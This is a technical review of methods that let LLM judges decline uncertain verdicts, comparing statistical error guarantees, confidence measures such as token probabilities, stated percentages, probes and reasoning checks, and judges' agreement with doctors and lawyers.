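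The certified threshold doesn't necessarily minimize total loss. Between 0.90 and 0.92 there are 70 verdicts, 10 of them wrong. If each wrong verdict has a loss of 1 and each declined item a loss of 0.2, giving these verdicts adds 10 to the total and declining them adds 14, so the judge should give them if loss is the only consideration. The certificate limits the average error rate of all accepted verdicts, while Chow's rule applies to each verdict separately. The certificate can therefore also accept verdicts that Chow's rule would decline. Under a 5% certificate, the least confident accepted verdicts can be wrong far more than 5% of the time if there are enough easy items to bring the average down.

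### Passing items along a chain of judges

*Trust or Escalate* uses this procedure with a cascade of judges that compare two answers. Each item goes first to Mistral-7B, then to GPT-3.5-turbo, then to GPT-4-turbo, moving on only when the current judge's confidence is below its threshold. If all three fall below their thresholds, the system declines. To estimate confidence, the system prompts each judge to imitate several human annotators and measures how much the imitations agree.

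Each judge gets its own threshold, set using only the calibration items that the earlier judges declined. Each threshold is allowed a failure probability of $\delta/3$, so the chance that any of the three judges exceeds the tolerated error rate is at most $\delta$. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them.

The researchers set $\delta$ at 10% and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits into calibration and test items, with 500 items for calibration (392 for Auto-J). The success rate is the share of splits in which the test error stayed within the target. Since $\delta$ is 10%, it should be at least about 90%. The table compares the cascade with GPT-4-turbo under two simpler rules. "Face value" accepts verdicts with a confidence of at least $1-\alpha$, and "observed error" uses the loosest threshold whose error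 rate on the calibration set is below $\alpha$. Each cell gives coverage, then success rate.

| Dataset | Target error | Face value | Observed error | Cascade with binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 10% | 89.6%, 42.0% | 57.7%, 47.5% | 55.7%, 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena (chatbot answers) | 15% | 95.2%, 0.1% | 60.9%, 54.4% | 63.2%, 91.0% |
| Auto-J (chatbot answers) | 20% | 72.0%, 2.4% | 42.9%, 56.5% | 42.6%, 90.2% |

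The observed-error rule misses its target about half the time, which makes sense, since it picks a threshold right at the edge of what the calibration set allows and the true rate is about as likely to fall on either side. The cascade fixes this with almost no loss of coverage. (The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the cascade also uses more judges.)

These coverage figures are out of date because the judges are from 2023 and 2024, but the method doesn't depend on which models are in the cascade.

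Whether a cascade saves money depends on how it measures confidence. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4-turbo handled only 17.5% of the evaluations, but each judge imitated five annotators, so the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once per item. When each judge imitated only one annotator, the cascade cost about two thirds as much as GPT-4-turbo alone, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

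### A looser rule with a weaker promise

The binomial bound is demanding, and Badshah and colleagues wanted to accept more verdicts. Their rule works like a budget. Each correct accepted verdict earns $\alpha$, each wrong one costs $1-\alpha$, and a threshold passes if the calibration set ends with a surplus of at least 1. This simplifies to

$$\frac{k + 1}{n} \le \alpha$$

In other words, the evaluator adds one imaginary error and checks whether the rate is still within the target. For a 5% target, 20 verdicts without an error are enough, compared with 59 for the binomial bound. There is also no stopping rule, and the evaluator uses the loosest threshold that passes. In the invented calibration set, a threshold of 0.92 passes because $15/330$ is 4.5%, and 0.90 fails because $25/400$ is 6.3%. Coverage is therefore 66% instead of 26%, with the same judge and labels.

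In exchange, *SCOPE* offers a weaker guarantee than *Trust or Escalate*. *Trust or Escalate* limits the chance that the evaluator's own calibration set leads to a threshold that lets the error rate exceed the target. *SCOPE* guarantees only that the error rate, averaged over all the calibration sets the evaluator might have drawn, will be within the target. Someone who calibrates once and then grades a million answers would probably prefer the guarantee in *Trust or Escalate*.

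The researchers tested the rule on 2,000 comparisons each from MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, using half for calibration in each of 1,000 random splits. The judges were three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-70B. Their confidence came from asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities. With a 10% target, coverage depended heavily on the judge and the dataset:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
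|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 24.6% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 54.3% |
| RewardBench | 59.4% | 89.2% | 98.3% | 93.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 43.0% | 46.6% | 55.1% | 58.3% |

The average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% in all twelve cases. Badshah and colleagues report the average and its spread, but not how often individual splits met the target. With averages this close to the target, a large share of the splits presumably exceeded it. A stricter target of 5% also left little coverage on MT-Bench, 1.8% for the smallest judge and 7.2% for Llama-3.1-70B.

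Even the guarantee about averages doesn't hold exactly. If a judge is wrong on 12% of items, its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, and the target is 10%, then it should always decline, because every threshold has a true error rate of 12%. But in about 28% of calibration sets, the ten most confident verdicts will all be correct by luck, which is enough to pass. The judge will then give verdicts that are wrong 12% of the time. Averaging over calibration sets doesn't help, because the sets on which the judge declines everything contribute no verdicts to the average.

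The proof in *SCOPE* is wrong because it fits the threshold to the calibration items alone, then treats the new item as interchangeable with them. Standard proofs of this type, known as *conformal risk control*, avoid this problem by requiring a loss that can only move in one direction as the threshold gets stricter. The loss here can rise or fall, because a stricter threshold removes both correct and wrong verdicts. Lin and Dong (2026) point this out for the same loss in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, which studies models that answer questions. Their method also requires every stricter threshold to pass, and they claim only that the error rate is controlled as the calibration set grows very large.

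The error this introduces can be small. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves that for a very similar rule the error rate is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n_{\text{cal}} + 1}$$

where $n_{\text{cal}}$ is the size of the calibration set and $K$ is the furthest that removing any one item moves the threshold, counted in places down the ranking. With 1,000 calibration items, a 10% target and an average $K$ of 5, the extra term is about 0.9 percentage points. Angelopoulos expects $K$ to be small when confidence ranks the verdicts reasonably well. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds that the excess grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate thresholds, but also that no proof can remove it in general. So the good results in *SCOPE* are believable for judges with useful confidence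 and a thousand labels. With fifty labels and a poor judge, the evaluator should use the binomial bound.

### Searching the web before declining

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* again uses the binomial bound, this time with a judge that gets three web search results when it is unsure. It sets one threshold for the judge's first verdict and another for the verdict after the search. The experiments used 2,000 questions from each of four factual question sets, with a failure probability of 5%. Each of 100 random splits used half the questions for calibration.

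When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers with a 20% target, the second step raised coverage from 59% to 100% on TriviaQA, 7% to 82% on Natural Questions, 3% to 100% on PopQA, and 5% to 74% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The average error rate was between 12% and 18%.

The paper credits the search results for these gains, but one of its control experiments suggests that they were only part of the cause. The researchers ran the second step with the same prompt but left the space for search results empty. Coverage on HotpotQA still rose from 5% to 57%, compared with 74% when the results were included. Asking the judge to check its own first verdict raised coverage only to 7%. The search results did make the judge more accurate, raising its accuracy on HotpotQA from 58% to 76% before it declined any cases. But an evaluator who wants more coverage should try a different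 prompt before adding searches.

Average error rates stayed within the target in every configuration, including those with very weak judges, but a judge can always meet the target by declining nearly everything. With a 5% target, the same judge covered 12% of TriviaQA, and its coverage of the other three datasets rounded to 0%. An error guarantee is almost no help in assessing how useful a judge is without a coverage figure. The paper doesn't report success rates.

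The guarantee also has a gap, because the proof applies only to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. The system instead searches every combination of confidence values in the calibration set and keeps the pair with the highest coverage. With 1,000 calibration items, it may search up to a million pairs, any of which could pass by luck. Fixed-sequence testing solves this problem for a single threshold.

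The paper acknowledges this and reports a corrected version that divides $\delta$ by the number of pairs. The correction does give a valid guarantee for the chosen pair, but it can cost a great deal of coverage, as these results for Qwen3-8B judging its own answers show:

| Dataset | 10% target, uncorrected | 10% target, corrected | 20% target, uncorrected | 20% target, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
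| TriviaQA | 63% | 1% | 100% | 93% |
| Natural Questions | 2% | 0% | 82% | 5% |
| PopQA | 87% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 4% | 0% | 74% | 30% |

Dividing the 5% failure probability by a million raises the number of error-free verdicts needed for the same 5% certificate from 59 to 328. The paper argues that this is far too strict, since neighbouring pairs accept almost the same items and so don't give independent chances of a lucky result. That seems right, and the measured error rates support it. But it means the headline coverage figures rest on the experiments rather than the proof.

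Testing fewer pairs would close much of the gap. With 20 pairs fixed in advance, the certificate requires 117 verdicts without an error. *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example for the statistics library MAPIE, similarly tests a coarse grid of threshold pairs for a judge that looks for invented claims. Each pair has one threshold for calling an answer unsupported and one for calling it supported, and the judge declines when its score falls between them. Three pairs pass, and with the best of them the judge declines about 8% of items. The judge's scores are simulated, so the example shows only how to run the procedure.

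### Where the guarantees stop

All of these methods assume that new items resemble the calibration set. *Trust or Escalate* tested its cascade on somewhat different items by calibrating on comparisons between one group of chatbots and testing on comparisons between others. The cascade still met its 15% target in 91.0% of splits, with 55.4% coverage. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* repeated its searches on two datasets after about three months. Most of the top results had changed, but the average error rate remained within the target.

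These are mild changes, since the type of question stayed the same. The paper advises recalibrating after any change to the task, the judge or the model being judged. This is awkward in reinforcement learning, where the policy changes with every update and a calibration set made from its early answers gradually goes out of date.

Ties cause a less obvious mismatch, because Badshah and colleagues removed every comparison that people had called a tie from both the calibration and test items. An evaluator can't do this with new comparisons, because nobody has labelled them. If the judge can only answer "A" or "B", any verdict on a tied pair is wrong, so the true error rate could be well above 10% unless the judge declines most of the ties.

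The guarantees also cover only the average over all accepted verdicts. Suppose a judge accepts 900 plans for common illnesses and gets 3% of them wrong, and accepts 100 plans for rare metabolic diseases and gets 40% wrong. Its overall error rate is 6.7%, which meets a 10% target but doesn't help the patients with metabolic diseases. Setting a separate threshold for each field would help, since confidence scores that are reliable in one field can be unreliable in another, but every field then needs its own labelled items. A 5% certificate would require at least 59 confident and correct verdicts in metabolic medicine alone.

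Finally, an "error" is a disagreement with the reference label, which may itself be wrong. Two of the three datasets in *Trust or Escalate* have only one human label per item. When the researchers collected three to five labels for some Chatbot Arena items, an average of 90.2% of annotators agreed with the majority on items the cascade had graded, and 81.5% on items it had declined. It is encouraging that the cascade declined the more disputed items, but about one label in ten still went against the majority on the items it graded. A judge that always matched the majority would therefore appear to be wrong about 10% of the time when checked against a single annotator, and could never be certified at a 5% error rate.

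*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* describes its method in terms of human labels, but the labels in its main experiments came from another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which compared each answer with the dataset's answer key. The researchers also tried stricter labels, which counted an answer as correct only if it matched the key word for word. On Natural Questions, with Qwen3-14B as the judge and a 15% target, coverage fell from 56% to zero under the stricter labels, although the judge's verdicts were the same. Whenever the judge accepted a correct answer that was worded differently from the key, the stricter labels counted that verdict as an error.

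## Where the confidence number comes from

Every rule in the previous section assumes we already have a number for the judge's confidence. Researchers have tried to get that number from a language model by reading the probabilities of the words it writes, asking it for a percentage, checking whether its answers are consistent, and inspecting its internal activations or written reasoning.

A method can be good at discrimination and bad at calibration, and how much this matters depends on how the evaluator sets the threshold. Suppose a judge's confidence scores all lie between 0.90 and 0.99, and every right verdict scores higher than every wrong one. With a fixed threshold of 0.8, this judge would never decline. But an evaluator with labelled items could find that all the errors fall below 0.93 and set the threshold there. Setting the threshold from labelled items uses only the order of the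 scores, while choosing it in advance also requires calibration.

Most studies measure miscalibration with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, with more weight on fuller bins. A judge that reports 0.9 on everything and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.2.

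Choosing a method by its ECE can favor one that ranks verdicts poorly. When Badshah and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-14B for its confidence as a percentage on MT-Bench, the ECE was 0.114, but the AUROC was 0.450, slightly worse than chance. Their own method had a worse ECE, 0.174, but an AUROC of 0.777.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a score for every possible next token. If the judge is about to write "A" or "B", with scores $l_A$ and $l_B$, the probability of "A" is

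$$p(A) = \frac{e^{l_A}}{e^{l_A} + e^{l_B}}$$

The confidence is $p(A)$ or $p(B)$, whichever is larger. The model computes these scores anyway, so the method needs no extra calls.

But many companies withhold or restrict the scores. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that Anthropic has never provided them for Claude, Google withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards, and OpenAI provides them for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only in some configurations. For GPT-5.4, they are available only with reasoning switched off.

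The probabilities can also be nearly constant. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote its verdicts in JSON in *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026), at least 99.4% of the token probabilities were above 0.999. A judge usually writes out its reasoning first, so the final token may just repeat a decision it has already made.

This makes any ordinary fixed threshold useless, though scores such as 0.9991 and 0.9999 can still be ranked. The ranking was also poor, with an AUROC of 0.371 on SummEval (checking summaries against news articles), 0.523 on FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia) and 0.511 on SciFact (checking claims against biomedical abstracts). The same judge's token probabilities were more useful on rubrics that the researchers' employer, the job site Indeed, uses to check AI-written text, where AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.995.

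For three Qwen3.5 judges, Qi and colleagues found that wrong verdicts tended to have higher token probabilities than right ones, with AUROCs between 0.32 and 0.49 on SummEval and FEVER. Making these judges decline when the probability was low would mostly have raised the error rate among the verdicts they still gave.

### A stated percentage

The simplest method is to ask the judge for a number from 0 to 100 along with its verdict. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens to the output, but the numbers are usually too high.

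*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one subtly wrong. The two most accurate judges were right about 77% of the time, with an ECE of about 12 percentage points. GPT-4.1 was right 63% of the time, with an ECE of 26 points. The worst, Mistral-Nemo, was right 20% of the time, with an ECE of 74 points.

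An accuracy of 20% on a two-way choice is far below guessing, so the scoring may have been stricter than it sounds, for instance by requiring the same verdict in both answer orders. If so, the figures exaggerate the weaker judges' overconfidence. Still, *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) also found stated confidence poorly calibrated on JudgeBench, with ECEs of 11 to 26 points for eight open-weight judges.

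Discrimination may be the bigger problem. In all twelve of Badshah and colleagues' combinations of judge and dataset, the AUROC of the stated percentage was between 0.45 and 0.50. In *Trust or Escalate*, GPT-4-turbo's was 0.55. Recalibrating such numbers would be pointless because they barely rank correct judgments above incorrect ones.

These are mostly older judges, and Hsiao argues that newer proprietary models behave differently. Hsiao's experiment used 2,700 items from AggreFact, a collection of tasks about whether a text is faithful to its source. Hsiao added two instructions to an ordinary request for a verdict and a percentage. One was a warning that the judge had been "consistently overconfident in past evaluations", and the other was to argue for "True", then for "False", and then decide.

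| Judges | Average ECE, ordinary prompt | Average ECE, both additions | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five older (such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4) | 11.3 points | 6.7 points | −1.8 points |
| Five newer (such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 11.0 points | 7.9 points | +0.7 points |

The newer judges were not much better calibrated than the older ones at the start, and ended up slightly worse calibrated. The extra instructions reduced the older judges' accuracy but not the newer judges'. The warning produced nearly all of the improvement in calibration, while the debate alone had almost no effect.

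A warning like this could improve calibration simply by lowering every number, without improving the ranking. Hsiao doesn't report AUROC, which would measure the ranking. The study does measure how widely the percentages spread across the scale, and the additions increased that spread, but random numbers would score perfectly on this measure.

Hsiao also compared stated confidence with G-Eval, a method that uses token probabilities to turn a judge's score into a weighted average. On SummEval, G-Eval's agreement with human ratings held up better on subjective criteria for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but stated confidence held up better for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. This is some evidence that stated confidence has become more informative, though it comes from two newer models, both from one company.

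Newer models also vary a lot when they answer questions rather than judge. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. It graded them by *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and reporting 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than 0.1875. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models.

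The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so these differences don't reflect calibration alone. But an evaluator can't assume that a recent model's percentages are trustworthy and has to test that particular model.

### Asking more than once

Another way to get a confidence number is to ask the evaluator the same question several times and use the share of votes for the winning verdict. Tian and colleagues asked each judge ten times, with some randomness in the output. The vote share had a worse ECE than a stated percentage for nine of the 14 judges. Claude Sonnet 4's ECE worsened from 18 points to 35, while DeepSeek-R1-0528's improved from 12 to 7. If a judge mostly repeats its mistakes, as Qwen3-1.7B did for Yang and colleagues, this method will give its wrong verdicts high confidence.

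Varying the prompt gives the judge more chances to disagree with itself. The method in *Trust or Escalate*, *Simulated Annotators*, shows the judge $K$ comparisons labelled by one human annotator before asking for its verdict. It repeats this for $N$ annotators and averages the probabilities:

$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, E_j)$$

Here $E_j$ is the set of examples from annotator $j$, and $y$ is the verdict, "A" or "B".

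Suppose a judge compares two treatment plans. Asked once, without examples and with plan A first, it gives A a probability of 0.95. With examples from five annotators, its probabilities for A are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.40. The average is 0.78, so the verdict is still A, but with less confidence.

When GPT-4-turbo judged AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, Simulated Annotators had an ECE of 0.095 and an AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.217 and 0.642 for a single token probability.

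Most of that gain seems to come from showing the judge varied examples and averaging, and only a small part from imitating real people. When the examples had random labels, the ECE was 0.113 and the AUROC was 0.705. On summaries from TL;DR, random labels also gave most of the improvement in calibration, but almost none of the improvement in AUROC.

Badshah and colleagues vary only the order of the answers, which takes two calls. Their method is *bidirectional preference entropy* (BPE). Let $p_{AB}$ be the probability that the judge gives plan A when A comes first, and $p_{BA}$ the probability it gives A when B comes first. Then

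$$\bar{p} = \frac{p_{AB} + p_{BA}}{2}, \qquad s = -\left[\bar{p}\ln\bar{p} + (1-\bar{p})\ln(1-\bar{p})\right]$$

The judge picks A if $\bar{p}$ is above 0.5, and $s$ measures its uncertainty, from 0 to a maximum of 0.69.

Suppose the judge gives plan A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.45 when B comes first. The average is 0.70, and $s$ is 0.61. With a confidence threshold of 0.75, the judge returns a verdict under the single token probability (0.95) and under Simulated Annotators (0.78), but declines under the average. A judge that always favours whichever plan comes first, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, averages 0.50 and declines at any higher threshold.

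With two options, the entropy $s$ always falls as the larger of $\bar{p}$ and $1-\bar{p}$ rises, so sorting by entropy gives the same ranking as sorting by that larger probability. Any gain therefore comes from asking with the options in both orders, not from the entropy formula.

Compared with a single token probability, BPE raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07 for Qwen2.5-14B but by less than 0.01 for Llama-3.1-70B. BPE can't correct a bias unrelated to order, such as a preference for longer answers, because the judge will favor the longer answer in both positions.

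Badshah and colleagues compared BPE with Simulated Annotators on two judges, and BPE did better, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.81 against 0.59 to 0.69. But their version of Simulated Annotators counted votes instead of averaging probabilities. Five votes between two options can only give a confidence of 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0, so many verdicts get the same confidence, which may explain part of the difference.

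Evaluators can also combine different judges. Tian and colleagues had one model read several judges' verdicts and explanations, then give its own verdict and confidence percentage. The results depended heavily on which model did this. With Qwen3-235B, accuracy was 86.3% and the ECE was 6.4 points, compared with 80.0% and 10.8 points for a majority vote. With GPT-4o, accuracy was 49.7% and the ECE was 44.1 points.

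### Internal activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of these numbers that predicts something about the model, here whether its verdict is right. Radharapu and colleagues took the activations at the last token, from a layer near the middle of the judge, and chose the weights that minimised the Brier score. They drew their training examples from a set of about 23,000 labelled comparisons.

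A trained probe needs no extra calls. But it requires access to the judge's activations, so it can't be used with models available only through a company's interface. The evaluator may also have to train a new probe whenever the judge changes.

On JudgeBench, which the researchers kept out of training, the probes' ECE was between 0.05 and 0.14 for eight judges, compared with 0.11 to 0.26 for stated percentages. The probes improved discrimination much less. Their AUROC, measured for seven of the judges, was within 0.025 of that of the stated percentages for all but one. So the probes would help an evaluator that uses a fixed threshold of 0.8, but would hardly help one that declines the least confident fifth of verdicts.

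On RewardBench, where the judges were more accurate, the probes were too cautious. Their ECE was 0.07 to 0.19, compared with 0.08 or less for the stated percentages. Radharapu and colleagues point out that high stated confidence looks well calibrated when the judge is right nearly all the time. They argue that caution is preferable in areas such as medicine, where a wrong verdict has serious consequences. That may be true, but a cautious probe with a fixed threshold will also make the judge decline to grade too many easy items.

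### Checking the written reasoning

Qi and colleagues estimate confidence from the reasoning that the judge writes before its verdict. The judge lists the claims in a text, compares each with a source document and then passes or fails the text. Their method, VERDI, measures three things:

- *Step-verdict alignment*: the share of the judge's intermediate conclusions that support its final verdict
- *Claim-level margin*: the share of claims on the majority side, so a 5–5 split scores 0.5
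- *Evidence grounding*: the share of the judge's quotations that really appear in the source, with longer quotations counting for more

VERDI also counts features such as words, negations and hedges like "unclear". A logistic regression fitted on labelled verdicts turns all of this into a probability. This requires no extra calls if the judge already writes out its reasoning.

The idea is that a judge's reasoning often contradicts its verdict when the verdict is wrong. But reasoning can also contradict a correct verdict. In one of the paper's examples, an AI makes three claims about a job applicant. The résumé supports two, and the third is invented. The rubric fails any text with an invented claim, so "fail" is correct. Yet only one of the three reasoning steps supports "fail", so the alignment is 1/3 by the paper's definition (the paper gives 2/3). If the text had nine true claims and one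 invented claim, the alignment would be even lower, and "fail" would still be correct.

The results suggest that VERDI's performance doesn't come from alignment. On FEVER, alignment alone had an AUROC of 0.529, while the best single signal, the number of negations, had 0.718. Of the judge's errors there, 59% had an alignment of at least 0.8. In these cases the judge reasoned consistently to the wrong answer, which checking for contradictions can't catch.

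VERDI as a whole did better than its parts. With GPT-4.1-mini, its AUROC was 0.717 on SummEval, 0.737 on FEVER and 0.910 on SciFact. With GPT-5.4-mini on three of Indeed's own rubrics, sending 18% to 23% of verdicts to human reviewers would have caught 71% to 88% of the errors.

On the Qwen3.5 judges, VERDI's AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.70, compared with 0.32 to 0.49 for token probabilities. This comparison gives VERDI an advantage, because its regression could learn the direction of each signal from labelled items. An evaluator with the same labels could have noticed that the token probabilities ran in the wrong direction and reversed them. The table includes the resulting AUROC, which is 1 minus the original.

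| Judge | Dataset | Token probability | Token probability, reversed | VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | SummEval | 0.373 | 0.627 | 0.681 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | FEVER | 0.494 | 0.506 | 0.699 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | SummEval | 0.417 | 0.583 | 0.654 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | FEVER | 0.421 | 0.579 | 0.648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SummEval | 0.325 | 0.675 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | FEVER | 0.479 | 0.521 | 0.560 |

VERDI still does better in five of the six rows, but by less. Its FEVER results are also uncertain, with reported margins of ±0.13 to ±0.19, so the 0.560 could easily be due to chance.

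### Reward models

Some judges don't write anything. A *reward model* reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward $r$. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. The standard formula for the probability that a person prefers A to B is

$$p(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If plan A has a reward of 2.0 and plan B has 1.2, the probability is 0.69.

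*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate how sure the model is of the rewards themselves, which this number doesn't show. The first trains several small networks on top of a fixed language model, and the second trains several lightweight adapters that modify the language model's layers. The third calculates the reward repeatedly, randomly switching off some activations each time. These three use the spread of the resulting rewards as the uncertainty $u$. The fourth computes $u$ from a statistical approximation of how well the training data determine the model's final layer.

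Each answer then gets a range, $r \pm \beta u$, where $\beta$ sets its width. The model counts as confident if the two ranges don't overlap, so the judge can decline when they do. If $\beta u$ is 0.5 for both plans, A's range is 1.5 to 2.5 and B's is 0.7 to 1.7, so they overlap and the judge declines. If $\beta u$ is 0.3, the ranges are 1.7 to 2.3 and 0.9 to 1.5, and the judge picks A.

The preference probability is 0.69 in both cases. In the second, the model assigns A the higher reward with high confidence but still predicts that 31% of people will prefer B. An evaluator who compares each verdict with one person's preference would therefore find many "errors" among the confident verdicts, even with a perfect reward model. Someone who wants a low accepted error rate needs to check the preference probability as well as the ranges.

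In tests on RewardBench, the preference probabilities had an ECE below 0.1 for the two model sizes examined in detail. The ranges also scored well on a separate calibration measure, but that measure penalises a range only for being too narrow, so a range covering every possible probability would get a perfect score. No method was best throughout, and the starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that leave the language model fixed did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. *RewardUQ* doesn't test whether any of these estimates help when the reward model is used in reinforcement learning.

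### The methods compared

Only rows with the same source and dataset are directly comparable, because harder items or a weaker judge can change both measures. Each range covers the judges, datasets or rubrics in that test.

| Method | Access needed | Calls per item | ECE | AUROC | Source and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | 1 | 0.19–0.24 | 0.66–0.74 | Badshah and colleagues, MT-Bench |
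| Stated percentage | Text output | 1 | 0.10–0.19 | 0.45–0.50 | Badshah and colleagues, MT-Bench |
| Both orders (BPE) | Token probabilities | 2 | 0.14–0.17 | 0.69–0.78 | Badshah and colleagues, MT-Bench |
| Stated percentage | Text output | 1 | 0.11–0.26 | 0.47–0.69 | Radharapu and colleagues, JudgeBench |
| Vote over repeated prompts | Text output | 10 | 0.10–0.28 | not reported | Radharapu and colleagues, JudgeBench |
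| Linear probe | Activations and labelled items | 1 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.52–0.71 | Radharapu and colleagues, JudgeBench |
| Simulated Annotators | Token probabilities and labelled examples | 5 | 0.04–0.10 | 0.72–0.76 | *Trust or Escalate*, GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval and TL;DR |
| Reasoning checks (VERDI) | Written reasoning and labelled items | 1 | 0.02–0.12 | 0.73–0.98 | Qi and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini on six Indeed rubrics |
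| Reward model with ranges | Model weights and preference data | 1 or more | below 0.1 | not reported | *RewardUQ*, RewardBench |

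## Whether a judge's confidence holds in specialist fields

Most of these tests used general material, such as chatbot answers, news summaries and claims about Wikipedia articles. A hospital that wants a judge to check treatment plans needs to know how often the judge agrees with doctors, and whether the judge is less confident when they disagree. Researchers have studied agreement far more than confidence.

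### Agreement with doctors

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used judges in health care. In the 13 that reported a simple agreement rate, judges gave the same grade as experts on 66% to 96% of items, with a median of 83%. The lowest rate came from a judge deciding how closely pairs of biomedical terms matched, and the highest from four judges working together on multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines.

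A judge's agreement rate with experts depends heavily on whether it has to match any one expert or the majority. In one study, a judge matched at least one expert on 83% of items but the majority on only 51%. When the experts disagree, the looser standard gives the judge credit for siding with any of them. By that standard, this judge could grade every item and still meet a 20% error target, but by the stricter one it gets about half its verdicts wrong.

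Raw agreement is also misleading when one grade is much more common than the others. *MAM-AI*, a 2026 paper on a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five judges with physicians on 6,853 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so as *MAM-AI* (2026) points out, a judge that always returned "met" would look good. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

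$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each grade. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, while a judge that always returned "met" would have $p_o = p_e = 0.77$ and so a kappa of 0. In the ten health-care studies that reported kappa, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. The judge with a kappa of 0.59 had 80% raw agreement. Another judge, Claude Opus 4.6, had a kappa of 0.78 when validating medical concepts, but only 0.24 after researchers altered them.

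Judges agree less with clinicians on tasks that require more reasoning. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), a separate review of 49 studies, found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. The lower range mixes two different statistics, so it isn't a range of percentages. But physicians don't agree with each other much on complex reasoning either. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, agreement was 0.57 to 0.71 between judges and physicians, and 0.57 to 0.73 among physicians. On another benchmark, MedHELM, agreement was 0.47 between a panel of judges and clinicians, and 0.43 among clinicians.

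So low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the judge is worse than a doctor, but nobody can certify the judge at a low error rate against those labels. The review also found that 13 of the 49 studies involved no human experts, and that 36 used a judge from OpenAI's GPT family. A judge from the same family as the model it grades may have the same gaps in knowledge, and may then pass an error with high confidence.

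Agreement can also vary between criteria for the same answers. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compared how a judge, a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee graded AI answers to questions about eyes. The judge agreed with the senior ophthalmologist more than the trainee did on accuracy (kappa 0.788 compared with 0.664), but less on completeness (0.436 compared with 0.572). *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians, in which even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The paper recommends validating a judge on each criterion separately, which seems right given these results.

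### Agreement with lawyers

The worst result in law comes from *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), in which three models sat the exam for the Polish appeal board that rules on public procurement disputes. Each model wrote a judgment on an invented case, and the official examining committee marked it out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. GPT-4o then marked the same three judgments, using the marking criteria and a correct analysis of the case.

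| Model that wrote the judgment | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions (out of 30), committee | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three scripts, but GPT-4o passed them comfortably. It also barely distinguished the best script from the worst. Its marks for language were close to the committee's for two of the scripts, so most of the gap in marks came from the legal content. The committee found citations of articles that don't exist and real articles applied to the wrong points.

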